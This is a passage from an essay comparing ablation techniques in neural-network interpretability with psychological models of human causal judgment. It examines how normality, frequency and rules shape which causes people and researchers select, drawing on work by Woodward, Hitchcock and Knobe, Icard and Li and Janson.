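The stability parameter s, which sets how often people copy actual values when they sample counterfactuals, has a counterpart in ablation. Ablating C on a single input amounts to setting s to 0 for C and 1 for everything else. Averaging over the dataset amounts to setting s to 0 for every variable. Quillien and Lucas used the same value of s for every variable, which was 0.73 in the effect size model.

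Their urn games show how much this matters. If we treat each urn as a component that is active when it yields a coloured ball, we can calculate which draw would score highest when one draw is resampled, either in the actual round or by averaging the squared change over all possible rounds.

| Game | Draw people rated highest | Resampling in the actual round | Averaging over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
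| Study 1: four coloured balls, three needed | Rare | All score 0 | Rare |
| Study 2a: three coloured balls, two needed | Middling | All score 0 | Middling |
| Study 2b: same urns, black ball from the common urn | Rare | Rare | Middling |
| Study 3: orange and both purple balls, one purple needed | Orange | Orange | Common purple |
| Study 3: orange and only the rare purple ball | Rare purple | Rare purple | Orange |

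In Studies 1 and 2a, the player had one more coloured ball than he needed, so redrawing any single ball could not make him lose. Resampling in the actual round therefore gives every draw a score of 0, although people rated some draws clearly higher than others. In the other three games, its top-ranked draw is the same as people's. Averaging over all rounds matches people's judgments in Studies 1 and 2a but not in the other three games, because the average doesn't depend on what the player actually drew.

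An intermediate procedure gets all five right. It keeps each actual draw with probability 0.73 and otherwise redraws it, then redraws the ball under test in the same way and averages the squared change in the result. In Study 2a, for example, the middling draw has the largest average, with the rare, middling and common draws in the ratio 28:31:4. In Study 2b, the rare draw's average is larger than the middling draw's, in the ratio 129:72.

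Quillien and Lucas chose 0.73 to fit data that included Studies 2 and 3, so this success is not independent evidence about people. But it shows that ablation and the human models differ here only in a setting that a researcher could change. In a network, a researcher could mix activations from the current input with activations from random inputs in each run, and vary the proportion.

### A dataset has frequencies but no rules

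Suppose that the professor and the assistant in the pen story each take a pen 80% of the time. In a conjunctive circuit, resampling either person's action lowers the output by 0.2 on average, so ablation would not favour either one. But people select the professor, who broke a rule.

Under the invented values used to illustrate Bear and colleagues' findings, people would imagine the professor leaving the pen 71% of the time. Replacing 20% with 71% raises the professor's drop to 0.71, while the assistant's stays at 0.2. The procedure can give the human answer only if someone changes the probabilities to reflect the rule.

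A researcher could in principle do this by drawing some replacements more often than others. Redwood Research experimented with a generalised form of causal scrubbing in which a hypothesis specifies unequal probabilities for different replacements. They wanted to allow replacements from inputs that only approximately share a feature, which the standard method forbids, and their reason was unrelated to norms.

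The difficulty is finding a source for the weights. A dataset may contain the sentence "professors must not take the pens", and the network may process it correctly, but that sentence is only one more input. It does not make activations that represent a professor taking a pen less frequent in the rest of the dataset.

Norms of proper functioning are also hard to apply to network components. People treat a faulty lever as abnormal, even if it fails often, because they know what it is supposed to do. Training does not assign a stated purpose to each component, so it is often unclear what would count as a malfunction.

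### Who chooses the distribution

The frequencies also depend on which dataset the researcher chooses. Suppose C responds to legal language and is active on 10% of web pages but 90% of contracts. For the same network and input, resampling C in the conjunctive circuit lowers the output by 0.9 on average if the replacements come from web pages, but by only 0.1 if they come from contracts.

In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a language model completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with Germany and "Joe Biden is the leader of" with America. Swapping activations between these prompts reveals components that distinguish the two leaders, but not components that register that the answer should be a country, because both prompts require one. A component that registers this is like C with p = 1, where every replacement is the same as the original, so the drop is 0.

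The same applies to the sentence in which John gives Mary a bottle of milk. Replacing the names shows where the model represents them. Swapping the giver and recipient, while leaving the first two names in place, shows where it represents the recipient's identity and position. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using small differences between prompts to explore what a component does, and a wide range of prompts to confirm an explanation of a whole circuit.

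Human judgments also depend on a comparison, which psychologists can influence by telling participants what usually happens or showing them the contents of an urn. But a sampling propensity is a fact about the person making the judgment, and psychologists can be wrong about it. If participants' ratings do not fit the model, the researchers may have assumed the wrong propensities. An ablation result cannot reveal a mistake of this kind, because the researcher chooses the replacement distribution as part of the question, and two researchers who get drops of 0.9 and 0.1 with different distributions may both be right.

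### Combinations that no input produces

The calculations so far assume that C and A are independent, but components of a real network often are not. If A is active whenever C is, and each is active as often as before, then both are active on 10% of inputs, only A on 80%, and neither on the remaining 10%. The output of the conjunctive circuit then matches C on every input in the dataset.

On an input where both A and C are active, resampling A still gives a drop of 0.1. The whole drop comes from runs in which C is active and A is not, a combination that never occurs naturally. The equation for this small circuit still determines the right output in those runs, but a trained network may have no sensible response to a combination it never encountered in training. Li and Janson distinguish this problem from the milder one of making the network treat one input as if it were another. When a replacement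 conflicts with the information in the rest of the network, later activations may become incoherent, and the resulting damage is weak evidence of what the component normally contributes.

Human counterfactuals can also combine things that do not normally go together, such as a gas grill's flame forced to low while the knob is on high, or a different winner in a single state in the election study. The human models can handle these cases because they assume that the person knows an equation covering them. The models also preserve many connections between events, since anything downstream of an altered event changes with it.

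The problem grows when a researcher resamples many parts separately. In Redwood Research's work on strings of parentheses, testing the final explanation combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run. The method limits this mixing by taking all the supposedly unimportant signals entering a given component from the same random input.

Separate draws can even make an explanation look better than it is. Suppose two components always have the same value, either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a later step adds them. The sum is +2 or −2, with a variance of 4. If a researcher draws the two values from separate inputs, they cancel half the time, and the variance falls to 2. If the lost variation was only interfering with the task, the network performs better after the replacement. Redwood Research give this as one way causal scrubbing can favour an explanation that leaves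 out a real connection.

### Links between the two fields

Mueller comes close to the comparison made here by applying philosophical theories of causation to neural networks. One example is a version of Suzy and Billy's rocks in which both rocks hit the bottle at the same time. The bottle still breaks if only one rock is removed, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause.

To find the missing causes, Mueller recommends a second test, in which researchers insert a high activation into an inactive component. A component counts as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour. C and A both meet this condition in each two-input circuit, however rare or common they are. Mueller's rule therefore identifies the causally relevant components but does not select among them, and selection is the part of causal judgment that normality affects.

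Mueller does not compare ablation results with people's causal ratings. The paper considers a theory on which a cause is whatever allows a shorter description of its effect. One of Mueller's reservations about the theory is that its proponents mainly meant it to capture people's subjective notion of causation. This suggests that Mueller was not trying to match human intuition.

Thomas Icard, who helped develop the necessity–sufficiency model, also co-wrote *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), which offers a theoretical foundation for explaining neural networks through simpler causal models. Both projects represent a system as a causal model and study it through interventions. This shared framework makes the term-by-term match less surprising, but it doesn't determine which replacement distribution a researcher should use or whether the scores should agree with human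 judgment.

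## A description of intuition or a standard of explanation

Suppose a researcher found a replacement distribution and a score that reproduced people's causal ratings for every circuit. Ablation would then be an excellent model of human intuition. But it would be a good standard of explanation only if people had good reasons for selecting causes as they do and those reasons also applied to someone studying a network.

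### Is selection arbitrary?

Many philosophers have doubted that there are good reasons to single out one cause of an event. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill wrote that the real cause is the whole set of conditions that produced the event, and that we have "no right" to give the name to one of them alone. Hitchcock and Knobe quote this passage beside one in which David Lewis declined to discuss our "principles of invidious discrimination" among causes. Lewis wanted what philosophers call an egalitarian account of causation, one that treats the lightning and the dry leaves alike as causes of a forest fire.

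Woodward finds two claims in Lewis's position. The first is that we can describe causation without mentioning selection, and the second is that selection depends too much on the whims of particular audiences to deserve a theory. The experiments on inflation and deflation count against the second claim, because the causes people select follow the same patterns in stories about offices, games of chance and colliding balls.

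Training in philosophy doesn't remove the patterns either. Hitchcock and Knobe surveyed 3,422 people, including 327 who were philosophy professors or had a doctorate in the subject, and the philosophers favoured the same factors as everyone else. In one story, a machine short-circuits when a red wire and a black wire both touch its battery, although only the black one should. Participants gave the red wire a causal rating of 4.9 out of 7 and the black wire 2.7. In another, a patient recovers after a pharmacist and a doctor both approve a drug, although the doctor's approval violates hospital policy. Participants rated the doctor's decision 3.9 and the pharmacist's 2.5.

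A regular pattern can still be a mistake, as optical illusions are. A full answer to Lewis has to show that selection is useful for something.

Woodward agrees with part of Lewis's first claim, that some causal judgments ignore normality. Coulomb's law gives the force between two electric charges regardless of how common charges of that size are, and a poison is just as deadly if people rarely swallow it. But Woodward denies that all such judgments share a single egalitarian concept. Asking about the total effect of one thing on another is different from asking only about its effect along a particular path, even when the causal structure is the same.

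This also answers a worry raised by the philosophers Bebb and Beebee. If a gardener fails to water some plants and they die, people say that the gardener's failure caused the deaths. They don't say the same about the Queen, who didn't water them either. If people are right in both cases, causation seems to depend on human expectations. Woodward replies that only the choice of question depends on us. Once we have chosen a question, it often has an objective answer.

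### Finding the best place to intervene

Hitchcock and Knobe agree with Lewis about causal structure, which covers everything one could change to alter an outcome. They think selection picks out what one should change. A student who fails a test could reflect that a lion might have eaten the teacher, but thinking about having drunk less the night before is more useful. They claim that people's habits of selection are worth having because they usually lead to good targets, not that people ask themselves which factor would be the best target.

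They argue for this separately for each kind of norm. For statistical norms, they imagine a journal reviewer who rejects any paper that uses the word "and" more than three times on a page. The author could avoid rejection by getting a different reviewer or by removing the word. Only the first plan is likely to help with future papers, because few reviewers object to the word. For moral norms, the reason is moral rather than practical. Stopping either the professor or the assistant from taking pens would have saved the receptionist's last pen, but stopping the professor corrects a wrong, while stopping the assistant inconveniences someone who did nothing wrong.

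Norms of proper functioning need another argument, since a misplaced wire isn't bad in any deep sense. Suppose Lauren's job is to oil a factory's machines, and she forgets. The factory could make Jane do it instead, but its managers planned everything else on the assumption that Jane would be elsewhere, so moving her might cause a new problem. Getting Lauren to oil the machines as planned is safer, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the whole factory.

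Woodward gives a version of the argument that uses only frequencies and covers both kinds of causal structure. The table applies it to the two-cause example in which C occurs 10% of the time and A independently occurs 90% of the time. It shows how much the outcome's probability changes, in percentage points, if someone always produces a cause or always prevents it.

| Action | C, conjunctive | A, conjunctive | C, disjunctive | A, disjunctive |
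|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always produce it | +81 | +1 | +9 | +9 |
| Always prevent it | −9 | −9 | −1 | −81 |

In the conjunctive structure, C is a much better target for someone who wants the outcome and no worse for someone who wants to avoid it. In the disjunctive structure, A is a much better target for someone who wants to avoid the outcome and no worse for someone who wants it. People select C in the first case and A in the second, so their choice suits either goal.

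The best target for intervention depends on how easily a factor can be changed, as well as how often it occurs. Lightning, for example, is rare, but nobody can easily produce or prevent it. Woodward suggests testing whether the difficulty of changing a factor affects whether people select it as a cause. Hitchcock and Knobe accept that causal selection won't always find the best intervention, but say it only needs to do so generally.

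It is harder to explain why anyone needs selection for this purpose, since someone who knows the causal structure and the frequencies can calculate the table directly. Adam Morris and colleagues proposed in 2018 that causal judgments approximate how effective future interventions would be. Along these lines, *Looking back to plan ahead* proposes that judging what caused particular past outcomes is an approximate planning method, and that many such judgments together help to identify actions that generally work. This is a good reason for a person with limited time and memory to select causes, but a weaker one for a researcher who can run a network thousands of times and measure the effect of each intervention.

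### Causes that hold across circumstances

Another proposal is that people select causes that would produce the same outcome in other circumstances. Woodward described such causes in 2006, and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo argued in 2010 that causal claims identify relationships that people can apply in new situations. In the fire example, lightning would start a fire on most days because dry leaves are usually present, but dry leaves would seldom lead to a fire because lightning is rare.

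Psychologists often make a cause's robustness depend partly on how common the cause is. Woodward objects that frequency was never part of the idea. A cause is robust if it works under many conditions, however often it or those conditions occur. Robustness in this sense is valuable, but it can't by itself explain why people's causal ratings change when only frequencies change.

A standard of explanation can favour a different cause from the one people name. In Woodward's example, malnutrition doesn't kill directly but can be fatal in combination with any of many infections. When a malnourished patient dies of one, doctors and coroners usually record the infection as the cause of death. The necessity–sufficiency model also favours the infection, because any particular infection is rarer than malnutrition. Yet it would usually be better to treat the malnutrition than to prevent each infection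 separately.

A hypothetical example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose 30% of a population is malnourished, each of ten infections independently affects 10% of people, and people die only if they are malnourished and have at least one infection, a combination that is always fatal. About 19.5% of people die. Eliminating one infection reduces this to 18.4%, while eliminating malnutrition reduces it to zero. Yet for a patient with a single infection, the necessity–sufficiency model gives the infection a score of 0.93 and malnutrition a score of 0.73.

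That result depends on leaving the other nine infections out of the description. If people also imagine that the patient might have caught one of those, malnutrition becomes more sufficient and its score rises to 0.90. With 20 possible infections, malnutrition scores 0.96, higher than the actual infection, which stays at 0.93. So Woodward's case may show more about which alternatives people consider than about necessity and sufficiency.

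Woodward knows of no experiment on such cases. If people select the infection, Woodward thinks they are often mistaken by their own standards, because they want to prevent deaths and have chosen a poor target for doing so. On this view, the purpose of selecting causes gives us grounds to criticise and reform how people select them. An ablation method that copied human judgments exactly would also copy these mistakes.

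People may also judge complicated systems differently from simple ones. In *Causal judgments in complex situations*, Lu, Bechlivanidis and Gerstenberg (2026) found that participants' judgments of complex scenes diverged from a model that simulates whether the outcome would have happened without a given cause. A model of how each cause affected the way the outcome came about still predicted the judgments accurately, which suggests that people may switch to tracking forces when there is too much to simulate. If so, ratings of two-cause stories are a poor guide even to what people would say about a network with thousands of components.

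### Necessity, sufficiency and attribution

Perhaps selection needs no practical goal, and people simply favour whatever comes closest to being both necessary and sufficient. Woodward agrees that both properties matter to many causal claims, and credits the necessity–sufficiency model with predicting inflation and deflation. But the model lacks a reason for combining the two properties the way it does.

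Judea Pearl had already defined the probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient. In the two-cause structures, this probability is P(A) when the outcome needs both causes and 1 − P(A) when either is enough. It doesn't depend on how rare C is, so it predicts neither inflation nor deflation. Icard and colleagues get those effects by giving necessity more weight when C is rare and sufficiency more weight when C is common. These weights fit the ratings, but they don't follow from the ideas of necessity and sufficiency.

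Icard and colleagues can accept this, because they offered a measure of how people judge causes, not an account of what causal strength is. A psychological measure needs to fit people's judgments. Someone who uses the same formula to rank the parts of a network needs a further argument that the ranking is good.

Woodward discusses a possible source for the weights, suggested by the psychologist Patricia Cheng. Suppose either of two diseases could produce a patient's symptoms, and a doctor doesn't know which is present. The doctor should suspect the more common one. If people treat disjunctive cases as problems of this kind, they will select the more common cause, and its score will be its frequency, as in the necessity–sufficiency model.

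A conjunctive case needs an extra step, since asking which of two necessary causes was responsible on its own makes no sense. People might instead consider why there is usually no fire. Either a missing match or a lack of dry leaves would explain that, but the missing match is the more common explanation, so they would select the match as the cause.

Participants in the experiments already know that both causes were present, but the proposal would require them to answer as if they didn't. Woodward finds this puzzling but thinks the proposal deserves more study. He points out that, on the intervention account, people also answer a question about one event by thinking about other events.

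### Informing a listener

People usually name causes to somebody else, and the listener can learn more from which cause they name than from the words alone. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, imagine that Suzy had to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. You know she was good at one subject and bad at the other, but not which. She says she got in because she passed anatomy. Most people would infer that anatomy was her weak subject.

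Kirfel and colleagues found that people make such inferences for both statistical and prescriptive norms. In one experiment, participants knew the causal structure and inferred whether the named cause was normal. In another, they knew which cause was normal and inferred whether the outcome had needed both causes or only one.

These results show that selection is informative when speakers follow a pattern that listeners know. They don't explain why people follow this particular pattern. If everyone named the normal cause in conjunctive cases and the abnormal one in disjunctive cases, listeners could learn just as much by reversing their inferences.

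In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) measure an explanation's quality by how much it improves the listener's decisions, compared with hearing no explanation. In their example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob asks why. He knows about the roof and the drought but not whether either can cause fires. "Because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" would each let him rule out one possible causal structure. But Bob's own roof is thatched and he is wondering whether to replace it, so the first answer is more useful to him.

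Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener has to decide. For these cases, Harding and colleagues suppose that the listener is playing a "manipulation game". He chooses one factor to change, and his score is the probability that changing it would reverse the outcome. In the two-cause example, C scores 0.9 and A scores 0.1 in the conjunctive structure, and these scores swap in the disjunctive one. The scores are the sums of the two rows in the table of interventions, ignoring the signs. A helpful speaker therefore names the rare cause when both are necessary and the common cause when either is enough.

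The game explains choices between causes better than it explains ratings of a single cause. In the conjunctive structure, C's score is the probability of A, so making C rarer leaves C's score unchanged and lowers A's, which makes C the better choice by comparison. To explain why people rate a rare factor higher when asked only about that factor, Harding and colleagues would need to add that people compare it with the other factor anyway.

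Harding and colleagues' account also implies that the best cause to name can change with the audience. In an old example they discuss, a physician attributes a fatal road accident to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence and a carriage-builder to a faulty brake. They argue that every answer must still cite a real cause, and that the audience only determines which real cause is most worth mentioning. This is their reply to the objection that the account lets anything count as a good explanation for somebody.

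This account gives the best argument for making ablation agree with human causal selection. Suppose a researcher studying a disjunctive circuit reports that the output came on "because of" component C. Readers who know the structure may infer that C is usually active, as they would in a conversation about exams. If C is active on only 10% of inputs, the report has misled them. The researcher could avoid this by selecting causes as people do, but also by stating how often C is active and leaving out the word "because".

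### Editing, predicting and listing

People who study networks will make different choices depending on their purpose in selecting a cause. A researcher who wants to edit a network so that it stops producing some output faces the intervention problem. The useful experiment is to make the planned change and run the network on the inputs it will receive in use. The tested component should take the value that the edit will give it, while everything else varies as it normally would.

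Random resampling can be a poor guide to the effect of permanently switching off a component. In the conjunctive circuit, resampling C on the current input lowers the output nine times as much as resampling A, but permanently switching off either component would turn the output off completely. In the disjunctive circuit, resampling on the current input gives both components a score of zero, but switching off A would reduce the share of inputs with the output on from 91% to 10%, while switching off C would reduce it only to 90%.

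If the edit deletes a component, zero ablation may be the right test even though zero is an unnatural value. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses it to measure how sensitive a model is to removing attention heads. Suppose a head's output varies between 9 and 11. Mean ablation replaces it with about 10 and removes only the variation, whereas deleting the head also removes the constant part, which later steps may need.

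Finding where a network uses information may not reveal where to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examines causal tracing, which looks for stored facts by adding noise to the input and restoring activations. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* summarises the result: the location that tracing finds doesn't predict the best layer to edit, although edits should work best there if that is where the model stores the fact. In GPT-J, the editing method ROME had an average success score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. This doesn't test resample ablation directly, but it is a reason not to assume that the most important component is the best target.

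Predicting a network's behaviour on new inputs is more like finding robust causes. For this purpose, the replacements should come from inputs like the new ones. If C responds to legal language and the network will read contracts, resampling from ordinary web pages will greatly overstate how much the output depends on C. Components that normally change together should also take their replacements from the same input, because drawing them separately creates combinations that the new inputs won't produce.

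When the new inputs are unknown, as they often are, it is better to report how the output responds in each condition than to give one average. "When A is active, the output follows C" is true of the conjunctive circuit on both web pages and contracts, and a reader can combine it with any set of frequencies. Woodward values this kind of knowledge in Coulomb's law. A complete list of conditions is impossible for a large network, but a researcher can still report results separately for several datasets.

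Someone who wants to list every relevant part should side with Lewis. Ranking parts by normality doesn't help with this, because it gives low scores to parts that matter but rarely vary. Suppose A is active on 99.9% of inputs and the output needs it. A researcher who resamples A 100 times has about a 90% chance of never drawing an inactive value, in which case they would conclude that A does nothing. The replacements should cover every value the part takes, with rare values tested as often as common ones.

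To avoid missing causes that back each other up, the researcher also has to vary the other components and, as Mueller recommends, activate components as well as remove them. This wider search might list parts that can affect the output but never do so on ordinary inputs, because an unusual replacement can activate a dormant pathway. *Position* (2026), a paper about causal claims in interpretability, observes that activation patching relies on the assumptions that replacements don't activate dormant pathways and that the chosen components include every causal pathway. It argues that researchers should state such assumptions. When listing parts, researchers could also mark which effects appeared only with values or combinations that the network never produces by itself.

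### A standard without normality

Optimal ablation chooses a replacement without relying on what is normal or what people would imagine. Li and Janson ask how well the network could have performed a task without a given component. They argue that answering this requires changing only that component and giving it a value that contains no information about the current input. Any damage beyond the minimum then comes from false information, so the right measure is the smallest damage such a replacement can do, which is the damage done by the best constant.

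The argument has a clear advantage over an appeal to intuition because it derives the method from a stated question. It doesn't matter whether the component ever takes the constant as its value.

Optimal ablation still depends on frequencies in the dataset, because Li and Janson choose the constant that works best on average over the task's inputs. In the conjunctive circuit with squared error, this constant is 0.1 if C is active on 10% of inputs and 0.9 if it is active on 90%. A researcher who uses optimal ablation doesn't have to choose a replacement distribution, but still has to choose the inputs that define the task.

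In the two-input circuits, as the frequencies of C and A change, the damage from optimal ablation relative to the output's variance changes in the same directions as people's ratings. Li and Janson weren't trying to match those ratings. The justification for their measure doesn't depend on how people judge causes, so the agreement doesn't strengthen it.

The main objection is that people don't always want to know the best possible performance without a component. Someone who asks why a model answered "Rome" instead of "Paris" has a specific alternative in mind. One can answer that question by inserting the activation from the Paris sentence, although by Li and Janson's standard this adds false information. People usually imagine a specific alternative in their own counterfactuals too, such as the professor leaving the pen on the desk, rather than an action that contains no information about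 what the professor did.

Li and Janson can reply that a score for such a contrast shouldn't be treated as a general measure of importance. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the difference. It compares three ways of ablating small groups of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and finds that using activations from an alternative input reduced accuracy the most. The paper attributes this to the replacement being "actively misleading", since it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. But the same replacements were selective. For neurons associated with language tasks, they reduced accuracy on those tasks by 19.6 percentage points and on other tasks by only 0.4. A misleading replacement can therefore show which tasks a component serves, even if the size of the drop exaggerates how much the model needs it.

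### Do rules belong in the description of a mechanism?

The argument for using frequencies is that they describe what the network will encounter, which prescriptive norms don't do. Two networks with identical weights perform the same arithmetic, even if one owner approves of the results and the other doesn't. Ablation scores that changed with the owner's wishes would no longer describe only the network.

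One reply is that selection was always meant to do more than describe. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that choosing the variables and deciding what counts as normal are both partly subjective, even though the equations are a matter of fact. A traffic engineer may blame an accident on the road's design while a sociologist blames the pub nearby, and both can be right. Halpern and Hitchcock add that people must be able to justify these choices, as a lawyer in court would have to. By the same reasoning, a researcher could use weights that reflect a rule if they state and defend those weights.

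This makes such scores legitimate, but not necessarily useful. In the circuit version of the pen story, weighting the alternatives by goodness raised the professor's score from 0.2 to 0.71. A reader who sees only 0.71 can't tell how much comes from what professors usually do and how much from the rule. It would be clearer to report the score of 0.2 and the rule separately, then use both to decide whose behaviour to change.

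A second reply is that norms are already part of many measurements. Researchers often score an ablation by whether the network still gives the correct answer, and correctness is a norm. Li and Janson avoid this by comparing the ablated network with its own normal output, right or wrong. When researchers do score by correctness, the norm only specifies which behaviour they are studying. It doesn't make some activations more likely to be chosen as replacements, whereas a rule in a sampling model of human judgment makes some alternatives more likely to be sampled.

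A network is an artefact with interdependent parts, so norms of proper functioning might seem more applicable to it, but nobody assigned jobs to its components. Hitchcock and Knobe argued that other arrangements in the factory assume Lauren will do the oiling, so a different arrangement may cause new trouble. Training creates a similar dependence in a network because it adjusts later steps to the activations they usually receive. An unfamiliar value may disrupt those steps for reasons unrelated to the component's role. This is a reason to prefer replacements that were common in training, but it rests on how often the activations occurred, not on what anyone thinks the component ought to do.
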